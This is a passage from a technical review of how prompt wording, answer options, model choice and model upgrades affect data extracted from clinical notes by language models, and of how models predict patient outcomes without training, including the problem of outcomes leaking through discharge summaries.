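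Dividing by Lⱼ, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps long answers from automatically scoring higher. A model whose probabilities stay the same across wordings scores 0. Suppose one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while another gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6. The model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The two log ratios are |log(0.4/0.8)| = 0.69 and |log(0.2/0.6)| = 1.10, and ψ is their average, 0.90.

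The index needs no reference standard and can show that a model is close to changing its answer. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, with the same probability, scores a perfect 0. The index also requires token probabilities, so users of GPT-6 Astra cannot calculate it.

### Adding information

Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared types of prompt rather than wordings. The simplest type put a short instruction before the text, and another left a blank for the model to fill. An "anticipatory" prompt was meant to foresee the next question. A "heuristic" prompt gave rules, such as how to recognise an abbreviation, and a step-by-step prompt led the model through intermediate questions. The table gives the accuracy of the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

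| Task | Plain | Fill in the blank | Anticipatory | Rules | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an abbreviation | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Treatments in research abstracts | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| What a word such as "it" refers to | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Whether the patient takes a drug | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Dose, frequency and route of a drug | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

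Adding rules and reasoning steps to the prompt helped most with identifying what a word refers to, where accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 on 105 examples. It did not help with identifying whether a patient takes a drug, perhaps because the plain prompt already contained all the necessary information. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the abbreviation test used only 55 notes, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.96 is five or six answers. The researchers also revised their prompts after seeing the results, which may have raised the best scores.

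The best type of prompt for one model could be the worst for another. When the task was to identify what a word refers to, the fill-in-the-blank prompt scored lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.60, but highest for Google's Gemini, at 0.81. Gemini's lowest score, 0.67, came from the prompt with rules. A team that moves its prompt to a different model therefore needs to test it again.

Sivarajkumar and colleagues also ran all five prompt types and took the most common answer. For GPT-3.5, this always did better than the worst type but never as well as the best. It is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labelled notes to show which prompt is best, though it requires running the model five times.

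Adding examples to a prompt can improve one part of a task and worsen another. In *Extraction of Substance Use Information From Clinical Notes*, Shah-Mohammadi and Finkelstein (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to find mentions of tobacco, alcohol and drugs in 500 discharge summaries and to label each use as "present", "past" or "none". The model treated "No hx of tobacco or EtOH", meaning no history of tobacco or alcohol, as if the note had not mentioned them. It also labelled "rare Etoh" as past use, although the patient still drank occasionally. When the researchers added examples that corrected such errors, GPT-3.5 got better at labelling the status but worse at finding the mentions.

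Newer models also benefit from better prompts. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) used small models to extract 19 types of information from progress notes. Prompts that described each type and gave examples improved the results, while telling the models about their errors added little. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), a program repeatedly revised the prompt and kept the versions that worked. This raised GPT-5's accuracy at finding errors in notes by 9.5 percentage points, and by 15.2 points on notes from a source not used to develop the prompt.

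Neither result shows that these models are sensitive to wording alone, because the better prompts may have explained the task better. The same applies to the layered prompts that Hu and colleagues used to improve concept recognition. In either case, a hospital that writes a careless prompt will get worse data.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often helps with mathematics and coding. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested it with 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, based on patient records, case reports and online consultations. They compared prompts that asked only for the final answer with prompts that told the model to solve the task "in a step by step fashion" first.

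Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's average score across all tasks fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. None of the other 13 gained more than 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost a larger share of their score than stronger ones.

To check whether their wording had caused this, the researchers wrote four more versions of each prompt and tried them on four models. Step-by-step reasoning still scored lower in all 20 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the loss ranged from 1.5 points with one wording to 3.3 with another, more than twice as much.

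The loss was greater where the reasoning was longer. The researchers compared both prompts on the same notes, so the difficulty of the notes alone does not explain this. The loss was also greater when the reasoning mentioned fewer of the medical concepts in the note. Numbers and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. These findings are consistent with errors building up over a long chain of steps, but do not prove it, because nobody varied the length or content of the reasoning independently.

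Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to hallucinate. OpenAI's o3 checked the models' reasoning on three difficult tasks, which involved predicting death or diagnosing disease, for claims that were medically false or unsupported by the record. It flagged 7.7% of responses from GPT-4o and 25.4% from Llama 3.3 70B. A clinical expert reviewed a sample and confirmed about 97% of the hallucinations o3 had flagged in it. One recurring error was to treat a condition from the patient's past as current.

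Some of the lost points may be due to formatting errors, since a model that reasons at length in writing has more chances to break the required answer format. The researchers had to exclude models from one analysis because they gave too few valid answers. The test is also less informative about models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering even when the prompt does not ask them to.

These results seem to contradict *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, in which reasoning prompts usually reduced hallucinations. But the tasks in that paper often required the model to work out an answer. In many extraction tasks, the answer is already in the note, so a long analysis can only introduce errors.

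The type of reasoning prompt probably matters too. GPT-3.5 did better with step-by-step prompts in four of Sivarajkumar and colleagues' five tasks but scored 3.7 points lower with them in Wu and colleagues' test. Sivarajkumar and colleagues wrote steps for each task, whereas Wu and colleagues deliberately used the same general request every time. A team that wants a model to reason should therefore write out the steps and check, on its own notes, that this works better than asking directly.

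### Why a rewording can change the answer

A language model turns each token of an instruction into a list of numbers and recalculates those numbers in a series of layers, so two instructions with the same meaning but different wording start from different numbers. They will produce the same answer only if the model has learned to ignore the difference.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how the difference develops inside models with up to 4 billion parameters. In an image classifier, pictures of the same kind of object generally move closer together over much of the network. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero to about 70 by the later layers. Liu and Chu relate this distance to the answer by an approximate inequality:

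|change in log probability of the answer| ≤ (how strongly the answer depends on the internal numbers) × (distance between the two prompts)

A large distance between two prompts' internal numbers makes a large change in the answer possible but not certain. When Liu and Chu set this distance to zero at one layer, the outputs became more alike. This supports their explanation, though two prompts with the same internal numbers would be expected to produce similar answers.

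Changing the order of tokens in a prompt had more effect than replacing a word with a synonym. In one comparison, typing errors had more effect than spacing errors or paraphrases, probably because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. Typing errors may affect larger models less. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's F1 on medical questions stayed at 0.84 after three character changes.

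A different explanation is that some instructions are ambiguous, so the model has to choose an interpretation, and a small change in wording can change which one it chooses. "List the patient's medications" doesn't specify whether to include the stopped warfarin. Similarly, "none" in Shah-Mohammadi and Finkelstein's prompt could mean either that the patient doesn't smoke or that the note doesn't mention smoking.

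Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared vague prompts with specific ones in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* and attributed a significant part of the reported prompt sensitivity to vagueness. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models correctly guessed 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. But vague prompts were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

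Yang and colleagues found that writing down every rule does not reliably solve this, because models fail to follow some of the instructions in a long list and because requirements can conflict. New definitions also had mixed results with the Chinese CT reports, fixing some errors and causing others.

The two explanations are compatible. Ambiguity can account for much of the difference between instructions that people write independently, like those of the 12 medical professionals, but not for why a typing error with an obvious correction would change an answer. A hospital can make its prompt clearer, but it cannot change how a commercial model processes tokens.

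### Do newer and larger models vary less?

Model size alone made little difference to sensitivity to wording in Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' results. The average standard deviation on yes/no tasks was 0.098 for Llama 2 13B and 0.112 for Llama 2 7B. Chatterjee and colleagues also report that more parameters or training to follow instructions does not necessarily make a model less sensitive, but that adding even one worked example almost always does. However, the eight models in their main comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

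Some evidence suggests that better models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Miao and colleagues tried six prompts on GPT-4 and found no significant difference between them in identifying contraceptives. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), researchers extracted measurements from reports on the heart's arteries using two prompts that differed only in the layout of the JSON template. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gave consistent results, while a Mistral model was very sensitive to the change. The study compared only two prompts, but it tested them on a real extraction task.

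Studies from 2026 still find large shifts, mostly in a different kind of task. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues gave 16 open models 200 multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the instruction and answer options the same but had GPT-4o mini rewrite each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing medical terms with everyday ones. They checked that the meaning had not changed using three models trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, then two language models and a clinician. This left 1,761 rewordings, about nine per question.

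On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of questions, the model was right with at least one wording and wrong with another. If each of nine rewordings had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, 61% of questions would have at least one change. The 15% to 37% range is lower, which suggests that the changes are concentrated in a minority of questions, where the model may already have been uncertain, although this range also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

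Reframing the question and switching to everyday language changed the most answers, while abbreviations and the passive voice changed fewer. Medical training made some models more consistent and others less so. A model's confidence often stayed about the same when its answer changed, so it was a poor guide to how stable the answer was.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the lowest share of questions that switched between right and wrong on the harder set, at 15%. But it answered only 29% of those questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model that is nearly always wrong has few right answers to lose, so stability is useful only if the model is also accurate.

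These models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to save memory, which made some less stable. On the easier set, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to 20% of questions with compression and 12% without. Alkaeed reports similar problems in another 2026 paper, where reordering a sentence did more damage than replacing words with synonyms. However, the models tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which were already old.

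Neither paper shows how much rewording an extraction instruction would change a current commercial model's output. The shifts may be smaller in extraction, at least for plainly stated facts, because many fields have an answer written in the note, whereas exam questions require the model to choose a diagnosis, often between close alternatives. A closer test would reword the instruction and leave the patient's notes unchanged. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) examines how the choice of prompt, model and schema affects extraction from discharge summaries.

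## How answer options and model version change the extracted data

Before extracting anything, a team has to word the prompt, decide which answers each field may take and pick a model. It usually makes each choice once and never sees what the alternatives would have produced. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, compared some of the alternatives on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

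Murin's form had 17 fields to be answered "yes", "no" or "not documented", such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, lives alone or saw the palliative care team. Another field gave the main reason for the admission, chosen from 47 categories such as stroke or heart failure. Murin wrote three prompts for this form. One explained the task in prose, one told the model to find the relevant passage before answering, and one turned the form into a questionnaire. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, both March 2026 versions, filled in the form at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off.

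Nobody labelled these summaries by hand, so Murin could measure how often two prompts or two models gave the same answer for the same patient, but not how often the answers were right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high because one answer is very common. Suppose a model reads the same 100 notes with two different prompts, each asking whether the patient saw the palliative care team. It answers "yes" to both prompts for 5 notes and "no" to both for 85. The answers differ for the other 10 notes, and each prompt gets a "yes" for five of them. The raw agreement is 0.90.

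But each prompt produced "yes" for 10 notes and "no" for 90. If those answers had fallen on the notes at random, the prompts would still have agreed on "yes" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of notes and on "no" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 is consistent with what a researcher looking for palliative care patients would find. Of the 15 notes that got a "yes" from at least one prompt, only 5 got it from both.

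*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared models with a clinician on 46 questions about each of 50 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clinician's answer 80.4% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. This implies that about 61% of the answers would have matched by chance. Gemini 3 Flash matched the clinician slightly more often, at 81.4%, but had a slightly lower kappa.

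Kappa is unreliable when an answer is very rare. If two prompts both return "no" for 98 of 100 notes, and each returns a single "yes" where the other returns "no", raw agreement is 0.98 but kappa is about −0.01. Murin therefore left any field with fewer than ten "yes" answers out of the summary figures.

### A denial and a silence

The invented note about the woman with a subdural bleed includes the words "No seizures", so a field for seizures should contain "no". The note doesn't mention diabetes, so a field for diabetes should contain "not documented". Perhaps she doesn't have it and nobody thought that worth recording, or perhaps nobody checked.

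Researchers have long worked on detecting denials. ConText, an algorithm from 2009, takes a condition that another program has already found in the text and searches the sentence for trigger phrases. According to *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch system, ConText assumes at first that the condition is not negated, is recent and belongs to the patient. If a phrase such as "no signs of" comes before the condition, or "is ruled out" comes after it, ConText marks the condition as negated. A trigger before the condition normally applies to the rest of the sentence, and one after it applies back to the start, unless a phrase from another list ends its scope sooner.

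Programs can now recognise negated conditions very well. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a classifier did so in MIMIC-IV notes with an F1 of 0.970, although the sample contained only 51 of them. But this kind of method starts from a mention, so it never has to handle conditions the notes don't mention. The same is true of the 2010 i2b2 challenge. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) lists the challenge's six labels for a mentioned problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and associated with someone else, and none of them means "not mentioned". A model filling in a form starts from the field instead, and has to determine whether anything in several pages of text counts as an answer.

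In the 2008 obesity challenge, experts labelled what each summary explicitly reported as well as what an intuitive reading suggested. *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* lists the options for the explicit labels as present, absent, questionable and unmentioned. According to *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, the training data had only a few "absent" labels and none for depression, since doctors seldom write that a patient is not depressed. Because "absent" was so rare, a system could ignore it almost entirely and still have high accuracy.

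### Merging "no" with "not documented"

Most of the disagreements in Murin's study were between "no" and "not documented". On 6,500 summaries that GPT-5.4 nano read with all three prompts, this pair accounted for 68.6% of the disagreements. Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

Murin then merged "no" and "not documented" into a single answer, "not yes", which cut the number of disagreements from 24,523 to 7,688. The table shows the effect on kappa for 1,500 summaries that both models processed. Each value is a median across the fields.

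| What changed between the two readings | Kappa with three answers | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The model, with the same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Merging answers always removes some disagreements, so the drop in disagreements alone proves little. Merging does not necessarily raise kappa, though, and for a few fields, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, kappa sometimes fell. Murin also relabelled existing answers, and a model that could choose only "yes" or "no" from the start might have answered differently.

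With three answer options, the larger model seems no more consistent across prompts than the smaller one when judged by medians, but the results differ widely between fields. For long-term cognitive impairment, kappa between prompts was 0.42 higher with GPT-5.4 than with nano. For acute kidney injury, it was 0.40 lower with GPT-5.4, but 0.06 higher after "no" and "not documented" were merged. Murin attributes such reversals to nano confusing those two answers. But the difference can turn positive only if merging raises kappa more for GPT-5.4 than for nano, so on such fields more of GPT-5.4's disagreement must have been between "no" and "not documented".

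Some of the disagreement probably arose because the prompts asked for different things. All three told the model to answer "not documented" when the record didn't mention an item, but they differed on harder cases. For a patient who was delirious in hospital but had no earlier dementia, the prose prompt and the questionnaire called for "no" on long-term cognitive impairment, while the evidence-first prompt allowed either "no" or "not documented". If a note mentioned a "palliative approach" without a consultation, the evidence-first prompt called for "no", while the other two stated only that this did not count. Careful human readers could also disagree on these cases, so the disagreement isn't purely sensitivity to wording.

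However, Murin had made the prompts more alike before the main test. The questionnaire often gave different answers from the other two prompts, so Murin had a model rewrite it, which cut the targeted disagreements on 150 notes from 547 to 75. Prompts that two hospitals wrote independently would probably agree less. This tuning also appears to have used nano's answers, which may have favoured nano in the comparison with GPT-5.4.

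Nearly a third of the disagreements remain after merging. In these, one prompt produced a "yes" and another did not, which can change the number of patients counted. In an example from *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, the records did not state whether a surgical patient had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours, but the model inferred a "yes" from entries about a dressing and an elevated limb.

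### When the difference affects patients

Merging is harmless for some purposes. A researcher who wants a list of patients with documented kidney injury needs only the "yes" answers. Murin suggests merging for such users and adding a separate field for the reason a "yes" is missing when that reason matters.

A risk score is different because it has to assign some value to every input. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients and six standard scores. One was HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low (0–3 points), moderate (4–6) and high risk (7 or more). Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated which totals were still possible and requested a missing input from a simulated clinician only if that input could change the patient's risk group.

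If a note supports 2 points but doesn't give the result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth up to 2 more, the total is between 2 and 4. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the program requests the troponin result. If the other inputs add up to 0, the program doesn't request it, because the patient is at low risk whatever the result.

This method put 99.4% of patients in the right risk group. When the code treated every unknown input as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients were placed in too low a group. That figure depends on the test design, because Vera Zúñiga deliberately left half the notes without enough information to determine the risk group. But real text can be just as incomplete. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the group only 52% of the time, and only 13% of the time for HEART.

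Marking an unknown input as absent is also much worse than the reverse, because nobody then asks about it. Haiku did this about once in every 45 patients. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, marked 17% of the explicit denials in the synthetic notes as unknown, which would lead at most to an unnecessary question. A hospital that can't eliminate both errors should therefore prefer a prompt that errs towards "not documented", at least for data that feed a risk score.

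### Options that overlap

Answers also become unstable when more than one option is true. Murin's form had a field for the patient's condition at discharge, with options that included "stable", "improved" and "unchanged". A patient recovering from pneumonia with a steady pulse and blood pressure is both stable and improved, and nothing in the note shows which to choose. With GPT-5.4 nano, any two prompts produced the same answer in this field for only 70% to 84% of summaries, although they almost always identified the same patients as having died.

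The prompts agreed on 96% to 97% of summaries about how independently the patient could manage daily activities. These are raw percentages, so a common answer may account for some of the difference. But the options "independent", "assisted" and "dependent" overlap less, and notes often describe the relevant facts directly.

Researchers sometimes remove an answer option because it overlaps with another. *Beyond Negation Detection* fine-tuned a language model on the 2010 i2b2 labels but dropped "conditional" because it was too easy to confuse with "hypothetical".

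More options can also mean lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested models on notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered 97.5% of yes/no questions correctly but named the type of disease correctly 91.1% of the time. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 97.0% and 88.0%. The comparison is rough because the researchers refined the yes/no prompts over several rounds but did not separately refine the disease-type prompt.

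The models also returned answers that matched no single option, such as "unclassifiable, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, HP" (HP is hypersensitivity pneumonitis). The researchers counted any answer containing "unclassifiable" as unclassifiable, and otherwise took the first disease listed. If they had always taken the first disease listed, they would have recorded that patient under idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, so the value in the database depends on the parsing code as well as the model.

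### Changing the model

In Murin's study, changing the model altered the data more than changing the prompt, most plainly for the main reason for admission. Switching between nano and GPT-5.4 with the same prompt changed that answer on 46% to 48% of summaries. Switching between two prompts changed it on 11% to 12% of summaries with GPT-5.4 and 26% to 32% with nano. Murin's conclusion that model size matters several times as much as wording therefore holds for GPT-5.4, but for nano, changing the model had less than twice the effect of changing the prompt.

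The changes were systematic. Vague categories such as "other" and "other infection" made up 44.1% of the admission reasons nano assigned, compared with 26.4% for GPT-5.4. Complications of cancer or its treatment rose from 0.4% of assigned reasons with nano to 4.2% with GPT-5.4. If a hospital processed its 2025 records with nano and its 2026 records with GPT-5.4, its database could show a tenfold rise in these complications even if the true rate had not changed.

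GPT-5.4's more specific answers may well be better, but comparing models only with each other can't show that. The closest outside check is a comparison with billing codes. For acute kidney injury, the kappa between nano's answers and the codes was 0.77 to 0.78. In 150 summaries, the patient had a code for kidney injury but none of the three prompts produced a "yes". In another 103, all three prompts produced a "yes" but there was no code. Someone would have to read those records to find out whether the model or the code was wrong.

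In *CareTransition-Audit*, GPT-5.4 was one of eleven models whose kappa with a clinician was near zero on questions about the patient's history and examinations, because the models failed to notice missing documentation. That test used only 50 summaries. Murin's study used far more, but they all came from one hospital, and it covered only three prompts and two models from one vendor, so other hospitals can reuse its method more safely than its numerical results.

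### Upgrading to a newer version

GPT-5.4 and nano belong to the same generation, so comparing them measures the effect of size rather than of an upgrade. Chen and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring the effect of an upgrade. They asked 12 models the same ten yes/no questions about the notes of 100 patients, and three specialists agreed on the correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 95.5% of the time and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 92.0%.

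Precision was similar for the older model (0.950) and the newer one (0.959), but recall fell from 0.913 to 0.796. A clinic that upgraded without changing its prompts would have missed about 20% of the true "yes" answers instead of about 9%, and spot-checking the patients marked "yes" would not have revealed the increase.

The researchers suggest that additional training made the newer model worse at following a strict instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", but they did not test this. They also used prompts refined on GPT-4o and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning turned off. A prompt written for that model might have recovered some of the loss. The result is evidence that an upgrade can make extraction worse, but because both Claude models are now old, it is weaker evidence that current upgrades usually do.

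Tests outside medicine suggest that the problem persists. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that version 3.1 had got right.

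*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) tested two replacement models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family for sorting research papers. With identical instructions, the models gave the same main label to between 74% and 98% of 125 papers, depending on the field. The guide recommends recording which model produced each entry and checking a sample of old documents after a change of model.

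Some differences after an upgrade are random, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Chen and colleagues found almost perfect agreement across ten runs at a temperature of 0, and 93% to 100% agreement between runs for reasoning models, which they had to run at a temperature of 1. For the longer task of labelling research datasets, *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers* found that repeated runs shared only 78% to 91% of their labels, depending on the model, though changes to live web pages may have caused some of that variation. Murin rules out randomness because the temperature was 0, but doesn't report running the same prompt twice. A team can measure this variation by running the old model again before trying the new one.

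All of this assumes the team knows when the model has changed. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends running an open model locally and locking its version. Chen and colleagues could do that with the two gpt-oss models, but they reached OpenAI's commercial models through a hospital gateway that accepts a general name such as "gpt-4o" and does not report which version answered. If the hospital assigned that name to a newer version, the extracted data could change even if the researchers' code and prompts stayed the same.

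## Predicting outcomes from records without training

When a model predicts whether a woman with a subdural bleed will leave hospital alive, no sentence in her record can confirm the prediction. Even if it quotes her notes perfectly, the model may still predict her outcome badly.

Unlike most extracted values, a forecast also has to be a probability. A doctor would act differently on a 5% risk of death than on a 40% risk, and answering "no" for both would hide the difference in risk.

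### Two ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a patient's risk from a language model is to ask it to write a probability. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts patients' risks from irregularly timed measurements, calls this the verbalized probability. Researchers can also calculate a risk from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the question is whether the patient will die, and the model gives "yes" a 12% chance of coming next, "no" 48% and all other tokens 40%. If researchers count only the two answers, the risk is 12/(12 + 48), or 20%.

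*TRIAGE* cites a 2024 test of six open models on five medical datasets. The probabilities the models stated in their answers were worse than those calculated from their token probabilities at separating patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. The gap was larger for smaller models and for datasets where one outcome was much rarer.

Rounding may be part of the reason. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that the confidence levels models state for their answers are mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of 5. If a model estimates patients' risks in the same way, many patients get the same number, and AUROC gives only half credit for a tie.

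A token-based probability, such as the 20% above, measures how likely the model is to write "yes" rather than "no", so it depends on the wording of the question as well as on the patient. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result is known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that either kind of probability can be accurate when the other is not, so evaluators should say which one they tested.

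Ordinary patient data can't easily teach a model to state good probabilities. *TRIAGE* points out that a dataset shows whether each patient died but not the patient's true risk. A model trained to write the outcome itself as a number would learn to state only extreme values.

### Discharge summaries that give away the outcome

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models, 5 BERT-type models and 11 conventional prediction models in tests run in April and September 2025. The generative models had to write out their reasoning and then state a probability. Each test set had 200 patients.

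The highest scores came from predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-IV notes. Without training, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an AUROC of 0.979 and GPT-5 had 0.976, compared with 0.915 for GatorTron, the best of the fine-tuned BERT-type models.

But these notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they know whether the patient survived. The researchers deleted explicit words such as "expired" and "deceased", but the remaining text can still reveal the outcome. The summary for the woman with the bleed might end, "Neurosurgery advised against operating. Family agreed to stop ventilation." Neither sentence contains a deleted word, yet a reader would have little doubt that she died. A summary that lists no follow-up appointments or discharge medications also suggests that the patient died.

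Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this leak and describe the test as document classification rather than prediction. Other details of the study fit that description. In the April tests, Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.966, while GPT-4o scored 0.940. This result is less surprising if a model only has to notice how the summary ends than if it needs good medical judgement about an uncertain future. The April prompt also included a sample answer that gave a 90% risk of death to a patient who was moving to a palliative care ward.

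Predicting readmission within 30 days is a fairer task, because the doctor who writes the summary doesn't know whether the patient will return. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 and GPT-5 scored 0.863. In the April tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.87 on readmission, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.58, compared with 0.976 on mortality.

One possible explanation is that the readmission test included 17 patients who had died in hospital, since both tasks used the same 200 patients. The researchers counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If they applied that rule to these 17, nearly a third of the 53 positive cases were patients who could not be readmitted. A model that ranked patients by their literal chance of readmission would put these 17 at the bottom, while one that ranked them by how sick they were would put them near the top. That difference alone could change the AUROC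 by up to 17/53, or 0.32, which is slightly more than the 0.29 gap between the two DeepSeek models.

If this explanation is right, the leak also inflated the high readmission scores. Nobody seems to have tested it, though, and R1's low score could have another cause. For example, the researchers replaced missing predictions with a probability of 0.5, which pulls the AUROC of an unreliable model towards chance.

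### Forecasts from the first day

The published version of *ClinicRealm* adds a test without most of this leakage. The test uses only notes from MIMIC-III that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours after admission. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908, GPT-5 0.898 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode 0.884. Fine-tuned GatorTron scored 0.880.

In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, DeepSeek-R1 therefore gave the survivor the higher risk about 9% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model on discharge summaries. Leakage probably explains only part of the difference, because the patients were different and first-day notes contain less information about how someone responds to treatment. Even a 24-hour limit doesn't remove every leak, because some patients die on the day they arrive.

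The generative models' lead over GatorTron is also small for a test with only 20 deaths. Moving one patient who died from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.05, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.028.

The fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them at most 512 tokens of text, while the prompted models could take 8,192. Discharge summaries are usually much longer than 512 tokens, and a day's notes can be too, so GatorTron probably made many of its predictions from a fraction of the record. However, its developers had included MIMIC-III notes in its pretraining, which may have helped it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the newer models "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT-type models on notes. Their first-day test better supports the more modest claim that a hospital can get a competitive ranking without training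 a model, which is still useful if it has few labelled records.

### Forecasts from tables

Generative models did worse with tables of measurements, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, than with notes. The table compares GPT-5's AUROC on MIMIC-IV with that of the best model trained on the full set of tables.

| Outcome | GPT-5, discharge summary | GPT-5, tables | GPT-5, both | Best trained model, tables |
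|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.976 | 0.813 | 0.920 | 0.943 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.863 | 0.657 | 0.738 | 0.825 |

Adding the tables to the discharge summary made GPT-5 worse at both tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra data dilute the strongest signals. For mortality, the strongest signal may be the text that reveals the outcome, in which case any other information could only distract the model.

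The mortality scores from tables aren't true forecasts either, because the models made the prediction at discharge, using the last value recorded for each measurement on each day of the stay. For patients who died, the final measurements came from shortly before death.

The prompt had a large effect on some models. In the April tests, GPT-4o's AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV rose from 0.77 with a basic prompt to 0.86 with a revised one. In the published version, the score was 0.762 with better formatting and instructions alone, and adding example cases raised it to 0.860. The higher score therefore isn't strictly zero-shot, although the paper calls it that.

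The revised prompt lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.968 to 0.957 on a second dataset, which covers patients with COVID-19 at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. GPT-5 also did worse on this dataset when the researchers improved the formatting and instructions.

The value of training a conventional model on a few patients depended on the dataset. On the MIMIC-IV tables, the best conventional model trained on only ten patients scored 0.800 for mortality, less than GPT-4o with examples. Training on the full dataset of 8,750 patients raised the score to 0.943. On the Wuhan data, CatBoost, a conventional model, reached 0.994 with only ten patients. A hospital with even a handful of known outcomes should therefore try a simple trained model before assuming that a language model will do better.

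### Forecasts before surgery

In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could predict the outcomes of operations from notes written beforehand. The patients came from three Seattle hospitals. The model received a description of the planned procedure and up to ten earlier notes, or a summary of them. The researchers tried prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with up to 50 worked examples.

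The table shows the best result for each task. The baseline is the F1 score of random guessing for the first five tasks and the average error from always guessing the mean for the three durations. The ASA class is a six-level rating of how sick a patient is before surgery.

| What GPT-4 Turbo predicted | Best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | F1 0.86 | 0.49 |
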